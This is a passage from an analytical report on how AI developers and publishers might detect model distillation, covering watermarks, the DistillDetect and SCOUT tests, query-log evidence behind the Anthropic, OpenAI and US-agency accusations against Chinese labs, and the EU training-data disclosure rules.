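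The watermark is also weakest in factual passages and computer code, because they leave Claude little choice of words, and these may be among the text a rival most wants. WM-Basin's successes all came from student models trained on long mathematical solutions, which allow more choice.

The watermark could help a publisher identify the model that rewrote its articles. If a developer had Claude rewrite a newspaper's 200,000 articles, every rewritten article would carry Claude's mark, since Anthropic says that even Claude's translations carry it. A model trained on the rewritten articles might pick up the mark. The newspaper would then have evidence that the model was trained on Claude's output (teacher provenance), but not that the output came from its articles (data provenance).

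The newspaper couldn't easily look for the mark either. Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people can't test for it because the labs keep their detectors and keys to themselves. Anthropic is letting selected groups try its detector, including regulators, researchers and news organisations. That detector looks for the mark in a piece of text, but the mark is usually faint in a student model's text. A test like WM-Basin would need Anthropic to generate fresh answers under decoy keys.

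No provider appears to have publicly identified a student model by its text watermark. Anthropic's account of distillation attacks on Claude, which Chang and colleagues cite, must rest on other evidence, because it dates from early 2026, months before Claude's text was watermarked.

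## Can a distilled model be recognised without a watermark?

A company that didn't watermark its model in time has to rely on the model's ordinary habits, some of which are easy to see. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Llama-3.3-70B used headings of the form "## Step 1" in all 200 of its sample answers to mathematics questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 66 of its 200. A student trained on such answers tends to copy these habits. But a model can pick up the same habits elsewhere, so a resemblance alone is weak evidence of distillation.

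### Why resemblance misleads

The Pythia family includes two models with 1.4 billion parameters that were trained in separate runs, one on the Pile and the other on a copy of the Pile without duplicate documents. Neither learned from the other. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared them using a published test of model ancestry, which counts how often two models choose the same next token. The two models had a similarity of 0.80, while a model fine-tuned from the first one scored 0.77 and ten unrelated models scored between 0.49 and 0.65. The published test would have classified the two Pythia models as related by descent, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

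The p-value is wrong because the ten unrelated models are a poor baseline. They show how often models with different training data agree, but the two Pythia models were trained on almost the same text. Large developers use overlapping web crawls, so any two of their models will agree to some extent for the same reason. Models built from the same base agree even more, regardless of which teacher they were later distilled from.

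Token probabilities alone aren't enough to identify a student's teacher. A tester could check which candidate teacher's answers the student predicts best, but some teachers write more predictable text than others.

### Comparing a student with its earlier self

The method in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, which later work calls DistillDetect, compares the student with an earlier version of itself, such as the base model that the developer fine-tuned. Membership tests use the same subtraction to correct for difficult text. For a prompt x and a candidate teacher's answer y, the score is

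f = −(ℓ_S(x, y) − ℓ_R(x, y))

where ℓ_S is the student's average loss per token on the answer and ℓ_R is the reference model's. A positive score means that the student predicts the answer better than its earlier version did.

Suppose teacher A writes short, formulaic answers, on which the student's loss is 0.60 and the reference model's is 0.62. Teacher B writes long, rambling answers, on which the losses are 0.95 and 1.10. The score, which is the reference model's loss minus the student's, is 0.02 for A and 0.15 for B. The student has therefore moved much further towards B, although its raw loss is lower on A's answers.

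The tester needs token probabilities from the student and the reference model, but only text from the teachers. It asks every candidate teacher public questions, cuts the answers off at 2,048 tokens so that length doesn't decide the result, and names the teacher whose answers get the highest average score. The tester doesn't need to know which questions the rival asked.

To test this, the researchers trained four base models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on about 1,000 answers each from Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They kept the 19 students that had improved at mathematics. Each method then had to pick each student's teacher from those three models and Gemma-3-27B, which had taught none of the students. These are the numbers of students whose teacher each method identified correctly.

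| Method | Llama's students | Qwen's students | GPT-OSS's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences | 7 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Similarity of meaning | 7 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Student's raw loss | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Loss relative to the earlier version | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The relative loss also worked when the tester used programming questions to test students trained on mathematics. In another experiment, 32 training answers were enough to identify the right teacher.

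The method is more sensitive to the reference model. For Llama students that learned from GPT-OSS, it identified the teacher every time when the reference was an instruction-tuned model like the student, but never when the reference was the base model. It also did worse when the researchers gave the Llama teacher a prompt that changed its style, identifying the right teacher for only two of four students. It identified the right teacher for three when they showed each candidate teacher some of the student's answers before asking the test questions.

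The p-values for these results go down to 3.9 × 10⁻¹²¹, or (1/4)²⁰⁰, which is the probability that a given candidate out of four would come first on all 200 questions if the rankings were random. But no real student ranks teachers at random. Even a model trained without a teacher would probably favour whichever candidate writes most like its training data, question after question. The p-values therefore support the choice among the candidates only on the assumption that one of them was the teacher.

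The method also did well on models that other people had trained. Given ten candidate teachers, it identified DeepSeek-R1 for all seven models known to have learned from it (six released by DeepSeek, plus s1.1-32B). When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method identified R1 for none of the seven.

The researchers consider this a serious limitation for closed models, which show users only a summary of their reasoning or none. I think the main cause is a mismatch between the training text and the test text. R1's students had learned from long reasoning, about 5,000 words per answer on one set of questions, but were tested on final answers of about 280 words. The method easily detected Llama-3.3, which has no separate reasoning. If the mismatch is the main cause, the owner of a closed model should test with exactly the text its customers received.

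### Was there a teacher at all?

A company that accuses a rival also has to rule out that none of the candidates taught the model. DistillDetect identifies the leading candidate as the teacher only if its margin over the second exceeds a threshold. The researchers ran each case twice, with and without the true teacher among the candidates, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Where the threshold came from | What it was applied to | Accuracy |
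|---|---|---|
| The 19 controlled students | The same students | 85.5% |
| Controlled students | Students from another base model, same teachers | 82.9% |
| Controlled students | Students of a teacher not used to set it | 60.5% |
| Controlled students | The seven real students of R1 | 53.6% |
| Six real students of R1 | The seventh | 92.9% |

Most of the errors behind the 53.6% were probably false accusations. The threshold was 0.067, and the smallest margin the paper reports for R1 on a real student is 0.105, so the errors presumably came from the cases without R1, where another candidate led by more than 0.067.

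The margin depends much more on the teacher than on the student. It is large for teachers that write out their reasoning and small for Llama-3.3. A threshold low enough for Llama-3.3's students is too low for students of a reasoning model, because the second-best candidate can exceed the threshold when the true teacher is missing from the candidates.

The full procedure is stricter, requiring a statistically significant margin for the same teacher on two sets of questions. When the thresholds came from students of the same teachers, it produced no false accusations but detected only 13 of the 19 students, including one of Llama's seven. When the thresholds came from other teachers, it identified the wrong teacher for 5 of the 19 students after the researchers had removed the right one from the candidates.

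This is less of a problem for the owner of the suspected teacher than for an outsider, because the owner can train students on its model's answers and use them to set the threshold. The table's last row is close to this situation, but it covers only one teacher and seven students, and in both versions of each case the student had learned from R1. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often the method would flag a model that had no teacher.

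### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

The researchers then applied the method to three models whose training nobody outside the companies that built them can fully check. OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, helped fund the work and employs one of the paper's six authors.

The strongest of the three cases is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, because the reference model, QwQ-32B-Preview, is its immediate predecessor. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first on both sets of questions, well ahead of the next candidate. The dates also fit, since the preview came out in November 2024, R1 in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March 2025. The paper says only that R1's outputs may have been used.

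For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller model from the same company. OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview scored near the top. All the differences between the two DeepSeek models affect the scores, including size and pretraining data, so this is weaker evidence of a teacher.

GPT-OSS has no suitable predecessor, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model, mainly to show what happens without a good reference. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest and o1 ranked low. The researchers call this result highly uncertain and note that o1 scores lower because it hides its original reasoning.

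They also tried a test designed for o1, which uses unusual characters, such as typographic symbols, more often than most models. The tester gives the model being tested each o1 answer as written and again with every unusual character replaced by a code, then measures how much the relative loss rises. It rose by 0.057 to 0.073 for four students that the researchers had trained on o1's answers. For nine Llama and Gemma models that had presumably not learned from o1, the change was between −0.073 and +0.037. The gap between the groups is narrow, and the loss for one of the nine fell by as much as it rose for any of o1's students.

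The increase was 0.937 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.831 for GPT-OSS-120B, more than ten times the increase in models that certainly learned from o1. A poorly matched reference model seems a more likely reason for such large numbers than distillation from o1. With GPT-OSS-20B as the reference, the figure for GPT-OSS-120B fell to 0.321. That is still far above the figures for the known students, although the two sister models would be expected to have had similar exposure to o1.

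The paper describes all three cases as a preliminary exploration that can't support definite conclusions.

### Grammar as a signature

DistillDetect needs the student's token probabilities and an earlier checkpoint, and a tester often has neither. Somin Wadhwa and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that needs only text. It replaces each word with its part of speech, so that "Let me start" becomes verb, pronoun, verb, and trains a classifier on short sequences of these tags. The classifier then assigns each of the student's answers to one of the candidate teachers, even when the real teacher is not among them.

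The Distillation Lineage Inspector, which Zhirui Zeng and colleagues published in 2026, instead tries to verify that a model was distilled from one suspected teacher. When only text is available, the tester must train imitation students for comparison, a step called shadow distillation, and also train an auditor model.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, from September 2026, presents SCOUT, which uses grammatical patterns without a classifier or any imitation students.

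1. The tester asks the suspect and every candidate the same questions, and counts sequences of three to five tags in the first 2,000 characters of each answer. Some are very characteristic. GPT-OSS-120B tends to drop subjects and articles, as in "Need third".
2. It averages the counts for each candidate into a profile and discards the 15% of patterns that differ least between candidates.
3. It measures the distance between each of the suspect's answers and each profile, and corrects for how close the candidates are to one another.

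The corrected distance from suspect S to candidate T is

Z(S, T) = average over questions of [δ(S, T) − μ(T)] / σ(T)

where δ is the distance on one question, μ is the average distance of the other candidates from T on that question, and σ is the spread of those distances over all questions. The lowest Z wins. Suppose the suspect's distance is 0.30 from A and 0.35 from B, so A looks closer. If the other candidates are on average 0.31 from A and 0.45 from B, with a spread of 0.05 in both cases, then Z is −0.2 for A and −2.0 for B. Everyone writes a little like A, but the suspect is unusually close to B.

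The researchers tested SCOUT on twelve public models that other groups had made by further training two of DeepSeek's R1 students. They used two sets of mathematics questions (OMI and s1) and two sets of ordinary conversation prompts (OASST1 and Dolly). The table shows how many of the twelve each method traced to R1.

| Method | OMI | s1 | OASST1 | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistillDetect, reference from before the R1 training | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
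| DistillDetect, reference from after it | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

SCOUT also did not assign either of the original Qwen models, from before the R1 training, to R1. The second row shows how easily a tester can choose the wrong reference. If the reference model has already learned from R1, subtracting its loss removes most of the evidence.

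All twelve models descend from two R1 students, so they are strong evidence that R1's style lasts through further training but weaker evidence about other teachers. The researchers also traced 13 public series of checkpoints, whose teachers included GPT-4o and Mixtral. In every series, the models moved towards the known teacher during distillation, and later preference optimisation and reinforcement learning didn't undo this. The analysis started from the known teacher, so it doesn't measure how often SCOUT would have identified the teacher unaided.

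SCOUT also did better at deciding whether to accuse any teacher. Of 19 small students trained on mathematics answers, it detected 18, and it made no false accusations after the researchers removed the true teacher. Of 19 students trained on conversation, it detected 15, again with no false accusations. In the mathematics experiment, DistillDetect detected 11 students and made three false accusations with familiar teachers and ten with unfamiliar ones, worse results than its own paper reported.

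SCOUT made no false accusations among 19 students, which is still compatible with a true false-accusation rate of about 15%. These students had also all learned from some teacher, so the result shows how SCOUT behaves when the true teacher is missing from the list.

### A second teacher can hide the first

The later training in those experiments mostly involved rewards for correct answers, not answers from a new teacher. Training on a new teacher's answers changes the result quickly. SCOUT was tested on students that had learned from one model and were then trained on 800 answers from another. It identified the second teacher for 29 of 36 students after 80 answers and for all 36 after 200. The result did not change for any student that continued with the same teacher.

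They then tried to find the first teacher by removing the second from the list of candidates. In a separate set of 18 students, SCOUT identified the first teacher for 15 after 5% of the second round, but for only 6 by the end of the round, the number expected from random guessing among three candidates. DistillDetect, using the original base model as its reference, also switched to naming the second teacher for 14 of the 18.

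A limit similar to the one for the data processing inequality applies to any test that reads only the model's current text. Take two training histories, one with the suspected teacher and one without it, that are equally likely beforehand. No test can tell them apart with an accuracy higher than

(1 + TV) / 2

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the two histories make the model write. It is 0 if the models write identically and 1 if no text could come from both. With a TV of 0.2, the best possible test is right 60% of the time. The experiments with a second teacher don't establish that TV had fallen that far, since they cover only a few tests. But a failure to find a teacher clearly can't show that the developer never used it.

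### The order of the teacher's training data

The methods above all look for style, which other models can share. The palimpsestic test by Kuditipudi and colleagues instead looks for traces of the random order of the teacher's training data. On a pair of larger Pythia models that differed in the same way as the pair with the misleading similarity score, only the model trained on the data in the tested order showed a correlation with that order.

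The test works best with token probabilities, but it can also use sampled tokens. In that case, the tester gives the model the opening of each of three million passages and checks whether it produces the correct next token. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one sample per passage gave a p-value of 0.00016, and four gave about 6 × 10⁻⁷.

A second version of the test works on text of unknown origin. The teacher's owner goes back to a late training checkpoint and repeats the rest of training several times, shuffling the data differently each time. If the text came from the teacher, it should be more probable under the teacher than under the reshuffled copies. With a tiny model trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to give p-values below 0.001 for 320 tokens of text. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but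 a quarter of the trials were above 0.06. This result is volatile because the researchers had only two reshuffled copies of that model.

This version might help a model's owner check whether that model wrote the answers in a rival's training set, if the owner can obtain the set. It would probably not work on the student itself. In the experiments with the tiny model, the test lost its power once the teacher had been fine-tuned on additional documents equal to 1% of the number in its original training set. A student trained only on the teacher's answers differs from the original teacher much more than the fine-tuned version does.

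### Image models and classifiers

In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the teachers of distilled image models. Their method uses the student's weights and queries to the candidate teachers, but none of the training images. For classifiers, it generates images that the student labels with high confidence, then picks the candidate whose output probabilities on those images are closest to the student's.

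With 100 generated images, the method identified the correct teacher for 87% of students on CIFAR-10, with four candidates, and 75% on a subset of ImageNet, with three. On ten public image generators distilled from three teachers, it was right every time with 50 or more images. In that test, the tester gave the student and the candidate teacher an empty prompt and the same starting noise, then compared their images directly.

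Shi and colleagues also varied how much the student learned from the teacher and how much from the correct labels. When the teacher had less than half the weight, the student could be as close to an independent model of the same design as to its own teacher, and the method failed. For the image generators, they also tried accepting or rejecting each candidate teacher separately. This was right for 86% of pairs with 50 pictures and 80% with 100. In two thirds of the pairs, the candidate was not the student's teacher, so rejecting every candidate would have been right for 67%.

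A student model may do a different job from its teacher, as when a company trains a classifier on pictures from someone else's image generator. The classifier produces only labels, which can't be compared directly with the generator's pictures. Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Training Data Provenance Verification*, compare accuracies instead. The generator's owner makes two sets of pictures with different prompts, trains its own classifier on one set, and tests both that classifier and the suspect one on the other. The suspect classifier should do about as well as the owner's if it was trained on the generator's pictures, and worse if it wasn't.

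Xie and colleagues report an accuracy of over 99% across four image generators. But their statistical test puts the burden of proof on the suspect. It assumes that the suspect did as well as the owner's classifier, and clears the suspect only if the suspect's accuracy is significantly lower.

Suppose the owner's classifier gets 82% of the pictures right. The validation set in the CIFAR experiments has 5,000 pictures in batches of 128, so accuracy would vary between batches with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. By my calculation, at a 5% significance level, the test would clear an innocent classifier only if it scored about 11 points lower, at 71% or less. A company that had trained a very good classifier on real photographs could therefore fail to be cleared. The test was highly accurate in the experiments because the innocent classifiers there did much worse than the owner's, which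 may not be true of stronger ones.

### When the teacher had a teacher

A candidate teacher may itself be a student of another model, which affects what a positive result means. In tests on seven models known to have learned from R1, SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all seven when choosing among the usual ten candidates. When six other students of R1 were added to the list, it identified R1 for only one, because R1's students write much like one another. DistillDetect, given the right earlier checkpoint, still identified R1 for six of the seven.

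SCOUT's correction can't remove resemblance that a suspect and a candidate inherit from a shared ancestor. It adjusts for how close each candidate is to the other candidates, and this adjustment is the same for every suspect. A reference model from the same line can remove this resemblance, provided that the model predates the disputed training.

A company could find its model at the top of the list of suspected teachers only because it left out the model that taught the rival. A careful tester would include the known students of each suspected teacher, but can't include unreleased models. If the result changes when closely related models are added, the evidence supports a claim about a family of models rather than a single one.

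The case studies show how complicated the relationships between models may be. R1 ranked first as a candidate teacher for QwQ-32B, while o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top for R1. If R1 learned from o1, and QwQ-32B from R1, then QwQ-32B could have picked up some of o1's habits without Alibaba ever querying o1. A test that identified o1 as QwQ-32B's teacher would then have detected a real influence but been wrong about whose answers Alibaba used. DistillDetect also assumes at most one teacher, but some models had several. The instruction data for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, include answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and SCOUT's measurements moved towards both after that training.

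The teacher's answers can also come from a public source. The s1.1-32B model was trained on a dataset of questions paired with R1's answers, and anyone can train on such a dataset without a DeepSeek account. A test that identified R1 as the source of the answers would be correct even if the developer had never queried R1.

Identifying a student's teacher also doesn't show how much the student took from it. DistillDetect identified the teacher of a small model that had been fine-tuned on only 32 answers, so a developer that used a small public dataset would probably get the same result as one that collected answers from a rival's service on a large scale. Answers scattered through a web crawl should leave a much fainter trace, but they could still bias the comparison. A reference model from 2023 was trained on fewer chatbot answers from the web than a student pretrained in 2026. The newer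 model may therefore predict the most popular chatbots' text better, even if its developer tried to avoid their output.

All these methods face a harder case when a developer has one model write the training answers and another rewrite them. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* leaves open whether its method would identify the first model, the second, a mixture or neither. The answer probably depends on how much of the first model's style remains after the rewrite. If little remains, the first model's owner is in the same position as the newspaper publisher.

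## What can a provider learn from its own query logs?

Query logs give a provider evidence that it can't get by testing a finished student model. They usually record the prompt, answer, time, account and network address for each request. If a rival collected answers to train on, the logs probably contain those answers and some trace of who requested them.

A provider's query log covers an earlier step than tests on finished models do. It can show that someone received the teacher's answers, but not that they trained a model on them. The recipient may have used the answers in a product, compared its own model against them, or never used them at all.

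### Patterns across accounts

A provider can seldom identify distillation from a single request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) quotes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any business customer might send. Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear when variations of such a prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

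Providers combine several kinds of signal. Request patterns suggest what accounts are being used for, links such as shared payment methods suggest that one organisation runs them, and metadata (the technical details that accompany a request) may suggest which organisation it is. A provider can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, it may correctly conclude that one organisation runs 500 accounts but mistake a software company testing its product for a rival laboratory.

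The signals matter most in combination because each account may send only a few prompts. In a campaign that OpenAI reported in September 2026, 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts over two days in July, an average of four each, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

Pooling accounts, like pooling articles in dataset inference, also magnifies innocent similarities. For example, thousands of people who use the same writing app may send nearly identical prompts through it. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) acknowledges that each of the common methods of collecting a model's reasoning also has benign uses, which makes detection "a significant technical challenge".

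Suppose a provider has 50 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers. A classifier that catches 80% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 20,000 distillers and about 50,000 innocent customers. Checking for links between accounts can remove many of these errors, but it can also implicate an ordinary customer who, for example, bought access from the same reseller as a distiller. According to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on an OpenAI post from November, OpenAI bans whole networks at once and has banned thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts in a week. Anthropic's February post doesn't give an error rate for its classifiers.

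### The accusations

In that post, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in the attributions, which it based on network addresses, metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors.

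Anthropic said the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It said the timing of MiniMax's queries matched the company's public product plans, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. If accurate, this is good evidence of who sent the queries but weaker evidence of what they did with the answers, since a company that merely wanted the best available coding assistant would also switch quickly.

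The post also says that some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a rubric. A student model trained with those grades as rewards might pick up none of Claude's wording, so Anthropic's log could be the only clear evidence that Claude was involved.

The figures for Alibaba are much larger. In a letter that became public in June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of 28.8 million interactions from 25,000 accounts over six weeks, according to CyberScoop. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to the company, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That is up to about 850 requests per account per day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.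 No person types that much, but a busy customer-service program could send that many requests.

Internazionale also reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations through Claude and trained on its responses. Anthropic's logs could contain those conversations, but any training would have happened on computers that Anthropic can't see. A company might also pass conversations through Claude only to give its customers better answers.

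On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

The agencies go further than Anthropic's February post in linking specific student models to specific teacher models. They say Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3 and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi-K2, but they don't say how they know. They also call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. No query log could establish that, because a log doesn't record what else a model was trained on.

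OpenAI was more cautious three weeks later. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the step-by-step working that OpenAI hides from users, and calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation". According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related, and attributed only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot. OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution and refused to give more detail "for security reasons".

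### A fall of 90 to 99%

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

Estimates like this are hard to interpret because a provider can count only the collection it recognises. Suppose rivals used to collect 100 million answers, and the provider recognised 80 million of them. If rivals now collect 12 million and the provider recognises 2 million, it will measure a fall of 97.5%, but the real fall is 88%.

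Even a real fall of that size could leave a lot of data. Of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain. About 2,000 worked solutions were enough to improve the small students in the TextSeal experiment. A frontier laboratory would need far more to improve a strong model, but the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a student gained.

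The content of the exchanges probably matters more. 凤凰网 describes an experiment from OpenAI's November post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, in which student models from the same base model trained either on a teacher's exact reasoning or on the summaries and final answers that users see. Students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. This supports hiding the reasoning, but it doesn't show that any rival has benefited from that reasoning.

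### Replies and criticism

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba hadn't answered requests for comment when Internazionale and the Chinese newspaper Global Times published their reports, and Moonshot didn't answer CyberScoop in July.

A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry replied to the advisory instead, calling the allegations groundless and saying that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li add that the agencies provided no evidence. In Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says that Anthropic is trying to kick away the ladder.

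The complaint about missing evidence is fair. The argument that distillation is common is weaker, because Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate and objects to fraudulent accounts and breaches of its terms. The ministry's statement, as Chen and Li report it, doesn't say whether the six companies collected answers from American models.

Beijing has made the same accusation against American companies, as Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reported in July. Query logs are little help in checking this claim, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight. An American company can download one and generate training data on its own machines, and the Chinese developer will have no record of it.

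Other critics ask how much the collection matters. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the performance benefit as the core question, and notes that some prominent early research on reasoning models drew on Google's Gemini. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures, which by October covered seven laboratories, measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole. The think tank CNAS (2026) takes the threat more seriously, arguing that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distil. That is plausible, but it depends on the developers having trained on the outputs they collected, which the published logs can't establish.

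### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't check the logs. Anthropic says it published its February post "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but the post only describes the evidence. Publishing the raw logs would be difficult because they contain customers' conversations and could show an accused company how the provider recognises it. An independent auditor could examine the logs in confidence and check the error rates.

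The dates in the advisory are easier to check, and some don't fit. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But some of the twelve are newer than R1. Claude 3.7 came out a month after it, in February 2025, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 in May, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. DeepSeek can't have used any of these to train the original R1, and the last three came out after the alleged collection period. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek updated during 2025. The mistake doesn't show that the collection never happened, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for which models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3.

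The advisory's list of Moonshot's teachers also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. If Moonshot ran it on its own computers, OpenAI would have no log of it. The agencies must therefore have had another source for this entry, perhaps a cloud company that hosts the model, or made a mistake.

Accusations are somewhat more credible when providers agree. According to Just Security, OpenAI's disclosure to a House committee about DeepSeek employees who wrote code to access American models corroborates Anthropic's account. The two companies observed different services, so the claim does not rest on one company's word. But Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, so one provider's mistake in linking an account to a company could spread to others.

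### From collection to training

A provider needs evidence from a rival's model or from inside the rival company to show that the rival trained on the answers it collected. Anthropic's February post doesn't mention any test of the three laboratories' released models. Style tests and watermarks could link a released model to Claude, but neither would show which account had collected the answers.

The log makes a more specific test possible. Because a teacher chooses its words partly at random, the answer it sent to a suspicious account is only one of many that it could have sent. The provider can have the same version of the teacher answer the same prompt again, with the same settings and watermark, and check which of the two answers the suspect model finds more probable. A model that never trained on the delivered answers should prefer them about half the time. If it prefers them on a share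 s of n prompts, then

z = (2s − 1) · √n

With 150,000 prompts, the number attributed to DeepSeek, a preference of 51% would give z = 7.7, which is overwhelming evidence. If the developer had trained on only a tenth of the answers, the preference might fall to 50.1% and z to 0.8, which is no evidence. With 13 million prompts, the number attributed to MiniMax, a 50.1% preference would give z = 7.2.

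As with a randomly chosen canary, the provider doesn't have to train an innocent model for comparison. But it must have kept the answers and the old version of its teacher, and it needs token probabilities from the suspect model, which are available for open-weight models. Rewriting the answers before training would weaken the signal. A positive result also wouldn't show who requested the answers, since the developer might have bought them from a reseller or found them in a public dataset. The provider would have to use account metadata to find out.

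The advisory recommends that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. If a provider chose the alterations at random and recorded them, the alterations could also act as canaries. However, customers whom the provider wrongly suspected would be paying for worse answers.

Internal records would be better evidence than any of these tests. A list of training files, an invoice from a reseller or an engineer's testimony could show that the developer used the answers, and perhaps what share of the training data came from them. Courts already rely on such records, as in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. An American provider would probably struggle to get them from a company in China.

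### The publisher has no such log

Query logs help owners who run their teacher models on their own servers. They are almost no help to the owner of a book or a newspaper archive, who needs to establish the provenance of the training data rather than of the teacher model.

The publisher's web server may have a record of a crawler copying the 200,000 articles, but this also would not establish that the articles were used for training. A developer that bought the archive from an intermediary would not appear in the record.

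The exception is when a developer had a commercial model rewrite the archive. The model's provider would then have received the articles as prompts, and its log might contain both the originals and the rewrites. To use that log, the publisher would have to know which provider to ask and persuade a court to order a search before the provider deleted the records. If the developer had used an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider would have a log to search.

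## What do developers disclose, and can it be checked?

The developer that had the publisher's 200,000 articles rewritten can learn where its training data came from without a statistical test by checking its own files, unless it has deleted them. The European Union has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, and California since January 2026.

### The European form

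Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including developers of open models. They must publish a summary of the model's training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the AI Office, which supervises the duty, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

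What a developer has to reveal about the publisher's archive depends on how the archive reached the model.

| How the archive reached the model | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Its own crawler copied the newspaper's website | The site's name, if it is in the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content |
| The publisher licensed it | Only that such licences exist and whether they cover text, images or other media |
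| An intermediary supplied it privately | The dataset's name if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| It was part of a free public dataset | The dataset's name if it exceeds 3% of the public data of that type, otherwise a general description |
| A commercial model rewrote it | The name of the commercial model |
| An unreleased teacher trained on it | A general description of the teacher's training data, if known and as far as rightsholders may need it |

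The Commission says it added the last requirement partly to stop developers from getting around the rest of the form. A developer that trains a private teacher model on the archive, and the student model only on the teacher's answers, should therefore still have to describe the teacher's data.

Describing GPT-4o's training data reveals nothing about newspaper articles that someone later asks it to rewrite. The form has no field for such seed documents. The newspaper's website might still belong in the list of scraped domains, but the list covers only content "used for the training of the model", and a developer could argue that it trained on the rewrites alone. The synthetic data section also leaves out AI models used "to clean or enrich data". The Commission's examples are captions and depth maps, so a full rewrite probably doesn't qualify, but a developer that had a model lightly edit the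 articles might claim that the editing does.

The 3% rule also lets developers avoid naming some teacher models, because they report public synthetic datasets with their other public datasets. A developer that uses 10 trillion tokens of public text has to name only the public datasets with more than 300 billion tokens. A collection of 100,000 worked answers from DeepSeek-R1, at 7,000 tokens each, has 0.7 billion tokens, so the developer could train on all of it without naming R1. In the DistillDetect experiments, about 1,000 answers were enough to improve small student models at mathematics. This gap is probably an oversight, because the Commission lists information about distillation among the benefits of the summaries.

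The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether a particular work was in the training data. The Commission recommends that developers answer rightsholders' questions about websites that are not on the list, but developers can decline.

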